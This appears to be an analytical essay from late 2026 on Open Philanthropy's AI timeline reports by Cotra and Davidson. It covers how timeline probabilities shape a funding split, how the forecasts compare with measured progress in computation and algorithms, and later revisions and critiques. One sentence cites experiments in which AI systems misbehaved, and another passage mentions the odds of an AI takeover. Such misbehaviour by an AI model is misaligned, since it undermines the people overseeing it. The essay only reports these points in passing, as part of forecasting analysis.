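Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between AI safety and global health, and every doubling of a budget adds the same benefit, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes. In this invented example, doubling the AI safety budget is worth 400 points if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and 50 points if it arrives later, when other donors have had time to step in. Doubling the health budget is worth 100 points either way.

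Under that assumption, the value of giving a cause one more dollar is proportional to the value of doubling its budget, divided by the current size of that budget. The best split makes the last dollar equally valuable in both causes, so each should get money in proportion to the value of doubling its budget.

With a 5% chance of AI by 2036, doubling the AI safety budget is worth 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 50 = 67.5 points. AI safety should therefore get 67.5/(67.5 + 100) of the money, or about $40 million. This is a lot to spend even though AI probably won't arrive by 2036, because the work would be extremely valuable if it did and would still have some value otherwise.

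With a 15% chance, a doubling is worth 102.5 points and the best budget is $51 million. Tripling the probability raises the budget by only about a quarter, partly because the work keeps some value if AI comes later. If it kept none, the budget would rise from $17 million to $38 million, which is still less than triple because each extra dollar does less good than the one before.

The probabilities in the reports span a fairly narrow part of this scale. At Davidson's 8%, AI safety would get $44 million, and at Cotra's 18% it would get $53 million. A small change in probability could reverse the earlier choice between single grants, but it changes a whole budget only slightly. The head of the organisation's AI work similarly wrote recently that most of that work would be worth doing even if AI took a long time to arrive.

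The example leaves out the limits that staff described. A funder who would ideally spend $40 million but can find only $15 million of good projects will spend $15 million whether the probability is 5% or 15%.

### Did the reports justify a choice already made?

A sceptic might say that Open Philanthropy chose AI in 2016 and then paid for reports to defend the choice. The order of events is consistent with that, and the 2021 review described Karnofsky's essays on the most important century as drawing on much of the organisation's research.

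If the reports were meant to justify a shift in spending, the organisation made surprisingly little use of them when the shift came. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen defended the AI programme by pointing to rapid progress, wider agreement about the risks, experiments in which AI systems misbehaved, and competition between countries. For an AGI date, they cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where users' median forecast was then June 2033. They referred to the 2016 estimate but didn't list any of the five reports among the things that had changed their approach.

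The reports could have increased AI spending indirectly. People who read them, or read Karnofsky's essays, may have gone to work on AI safety and started projects that the organisation later funded. Since a shortage of people and projects was the limit staff mentioned most often, this could have mattered more than any direct effect on a budget. This is an inference, and none of the annual reviews measures the effect.

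Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left Coefficient Giving in 2025. In his letter about that year, Berger wrote that he had benefited greatly from their work but saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding a research team that would inform grants more directly.

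## How have the estimates held up by late 2026?

The forecasts for 2036 and 2100 can't be judged yet, but Cotra's median date of 2052 for transformative AI now looks too late to most people who follow the field. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, current expectations mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra was roughly right about hardware and budgets, but her biggest mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve slowly.

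Nobody can score the forecasts for 2036 until that year, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence about who forecast well. Cotra gave transformative AI an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, and Davidson's prior gave AGI 8%. If both have arrived by then, Cotra will have given the outcome 2.25 times as much probability as Davidson did. If neither has, Davidson will have given the outcome only 1.12 times as much probability as Cotra did (92% versus 82%).

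Cotra's definition also makes the estimates harder to check. As quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, it covers software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. If businesses adopted such software slowly, it could exist for years while GDP grew at its usual rate.

It is easier to check the assumptions behind the forecasts, and the predictions that people made for the years up to 2026.

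### Cotra's inputs

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when someone could afford it. That date depends on how fast computation gets cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Forecasters combine these factors into "effective computation". If a developer uses twice as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computation rises sixfold.

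Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with figures that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI in 2025. Crox was checking Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. The first figure in the middle column follows from the two below it.

| | Yearly growth Cotra expected | Yearly growth in Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
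| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The factor by which effective computation grew each year was therefore about three times what Cotra expected. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 and computation for a factor of 1.3. Effective computation would take 18 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude at her rate, and less than ten years at the faster rate.

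Crox's figures combine data from 2020 to 2025 with companies' plans for the next few years, so they are partly a forecast. That may be why Crox's growth rate for computation is lower than the fivefold a year that Epoch AI has measured for leading language models since 2020.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she thought researchers could make faster progress on a narrow test than on training a transformative system. Most of the error would have remained without this adjustment, since a 16-month halving time means efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and ImageNet had become an easy one.

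Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, but her forecast still understated the uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that the model used single fixed values for the improvement of algorithms and the fall in computing prices, where it should have used ranges. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

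Her other inputs were more accurate. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, a fall of 24% a year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put the actual fall at around 30% a year over the past decade. Recently, though, demand has grown faster than supply, and the cost of renting an H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Cotra also expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. That was a few times too high, judging by the runs whose costs outsiders can estimate, but much closer than the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024.

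### Was the method sound?

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander found this encouraging. He thought Cotra had understood how AI would progress, and that correcting one number would have brought her close to the dates people now expect.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this. It argues that combining rough guesses works only if you know enough to get each one within about a factor of two, and that nobody knew that much about AGI. If you estimate the number of car dealerships in a country from five guesses that good, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. Over 90% of Cotra's estimate of the computation in evolution came from nematode worms, which the post cites as a sign that the calculation no longer had much to do with its subject.

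Alexander answered that her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, based on a human brain learning tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. This supports her result more than her method, since a forecaster can't count on errors cancelling.

The post also argued that progress had sped up because newer systems use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, a factor Cotra's model left out. A commenter replied that this computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it moved AI ahead by about two years without changing the long-run trend.

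I would be careful about treating 2030 as a correction, since it is also a forecast and people can reach it in different ways. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, apparently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, recalled adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet soon after she released it and getting a median of about 2030. He disagreed with her most about how much computation AGI would need, not how fast algorithms would improve. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a model that gave 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's intuitions. The participant replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions.

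Cotra's idea that AI would improve fairly steadily with effective computation has held up well. Her estimates of how much computation AGI would need are mostly untested, because nobody has built it. The possibility that AI would be transformative once it could handle tasks lasting seconds already looks wrong, since current systems complete software tasks that take people many hours and have not yet been transformative.

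### How the authors changed their minds

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised the chance that it arrives by 2036 from 18% to 35%, and put the chance by 2050 at 60%.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of the AI system. She had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. For example, if people would need ten years to create an AI scientist, they would need only one year if AI first made their field ten times faster. She also became less sure that such a system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which she had expected to make training much more expensive.

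So her median changed partly because she had a different idea of what would transform the world. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that she listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. One reader of the 2022 post asked about that rate, having heard that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year.

Cotra has since joined METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In January 2026, the best system she knew of could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. She predicted that the best systems would do the same for 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By February, a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Seven weeks after her first guess, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours in *I underestimated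 AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Davidson's estimate also moved earlier. His 2023 model had a median of 2043, and by early 2024 he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, according to Understanding AI.

Karnofsky's current view of timelines is less clear. In a LessWrong reply that appears to be his, he said that one of his older posts was the best public description of how he saw timelines in November 2021 and for several years before. He did revise his view of the risk of an AI takeover. In late 2022 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%, and he would now lower the upper figure to perhaps 50%.

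### Who underestimated AI?

Cotra's mistake was common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

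Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, and two of the five he made formally were still much too slow.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
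| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores. On the curve they tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

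Fast progress makes optimistic forecasters look good, so 18 months can't show that company leaders are the best forecasters in general. Progress was still slower on most measures than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

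Most forecasters also expected that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by this point, and Todd judged that they were right. This is relevant to Open Philanthropy's reports because Cotra and Davidson were interested in economic growth as well as AI's abilities. AI has improved faster than Cotra assumed, but we don't yet know whether it can produce 30% growth.

### What forecasters expect now

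Google DeepMind's leaders give some of the shortest timelines. Co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

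In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI having such a large effect on progress by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although they want companies to do so.

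| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Software able to raise world growth about tenfold | 50% by 2052 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 50% by 2040 |
| Davidson | Early 2024 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2040 |
| Ege Erdil | Early 2024 | AI able to do all remote jobs | In about 40 years |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years |
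| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

These definitions differ enough to change the dates. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive while the best scientists were still better than any machine. Hassabis sets a higher bar, and has proposed testing whether a system given only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Only Davidson also requires AGI to cost no more than a human worker. Someone could therefore accept Legg's forecast and still expect Davidson's AGI years later.

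The Metaculus median of June 2033 dates from mid-2025, so it is too old to reflect the past year's progress.

The best argument for later dates starts from the observation that AI does well at work with quick, clear feedback. As Wiblin explained, a computer can often check whether a program works, so developers can train a system on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Running a business gives much slower and vaguer feedback. AI managers still struggled in experiments where they ran a real shop and a café, dealing with staff, suppliers and paperwork.

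Results on software tasks can also make AI look more capable than it is. METR compares AI with people who have never seen the program they are working on. Someone who knew it well might finish in a tenth of the time. When a system has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, it typically completes a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. More attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but an employer still needs people for those it never does.

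Wiblin wrote in July, before METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. That estimate weakens one of his cautions, that AI might write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. It is less relevant to whether AI can run the café, and I think doubt about that is the strongest remaining reason to expect a long gap between AI that transforms AI research and AI that could replace most workers.

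### Too slow, or too far?

Yudkowsky mainly complained that Open Philanthropy had based its funding decisions on bad timelines. He recalled staff telling him that grants to his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would depend on views like Cotra's. He was not impressed that the funder had conceded a 10% chance by 2036, and compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship who announces a 10% chance that the ship will go down as early as next week.

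A participant who described the staff's views from the inside replied that many of them had expected AI within 30 years and thought they could do more good if it came early, so most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at that case. That spending is compatible with a late median forecast. If safety work is worth eight times as much when AI arrives by 2036 as when it arrives later, an 18% chance of arrival by 2036 accounts for almost two-thirds of the work's expected value.

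The grants only partly support the reply. Many early grants went to research institutions and training, which take years to produce results. A funder who took arrival within five years seriously would have wanted more projects that could finish sooner.

Public estimates may also have given later dates than private ones. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but wanted secrecy because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. This anonymous memory is weak evidence, but Davidson's work offers firmer support. An engineer on his 2023 model, which implied earlier dates than Cotra's, said its basic argument was in place by December 2021. Adding features and answering reviewers caused the long delay before publication.

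Another defender said it's too early to call Yudkowsky the better forecaster. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. He replied that "I don't know" would have been better than Cotra's numbers, and that he had at least told her which way they were wrong.

Davidson's prior is easier to defend against the charge of misleading the funder, because he never meant it as a final forecast and Karnofsky didn't treat it as one. Karnofsky's 2021 figures were much closer to Cotra's, so the charge applies more to her report.

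Internal documents could show that other staff did treat the prior as a forecast. The clearest evidence would be a grant assessment that used 8% as the chance of AGI by 2036 without adjusting for the state of AI. Other evidence would be budgets that assumed the chance fell with each year that passed without AGI, as it does in Davidson's formula, or staff forecasts that stayed near the prior after ChatGPT came out.

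The opposite charge is that Open Philanthropy moved too much money into AI on speculative arguments, when it could have bought malaria nets. Ted Sanders's contest entry put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1%, and anyone who agreed with it would have good reason to make this charge. Recent progress has badly weakened that argument. But a critic can accept short timelines and still think the money did little good. Berger was disappointed by some of the technical safety grants, and the $30 million for OpenAI may have helped speed up the technology the organisation was worried about.
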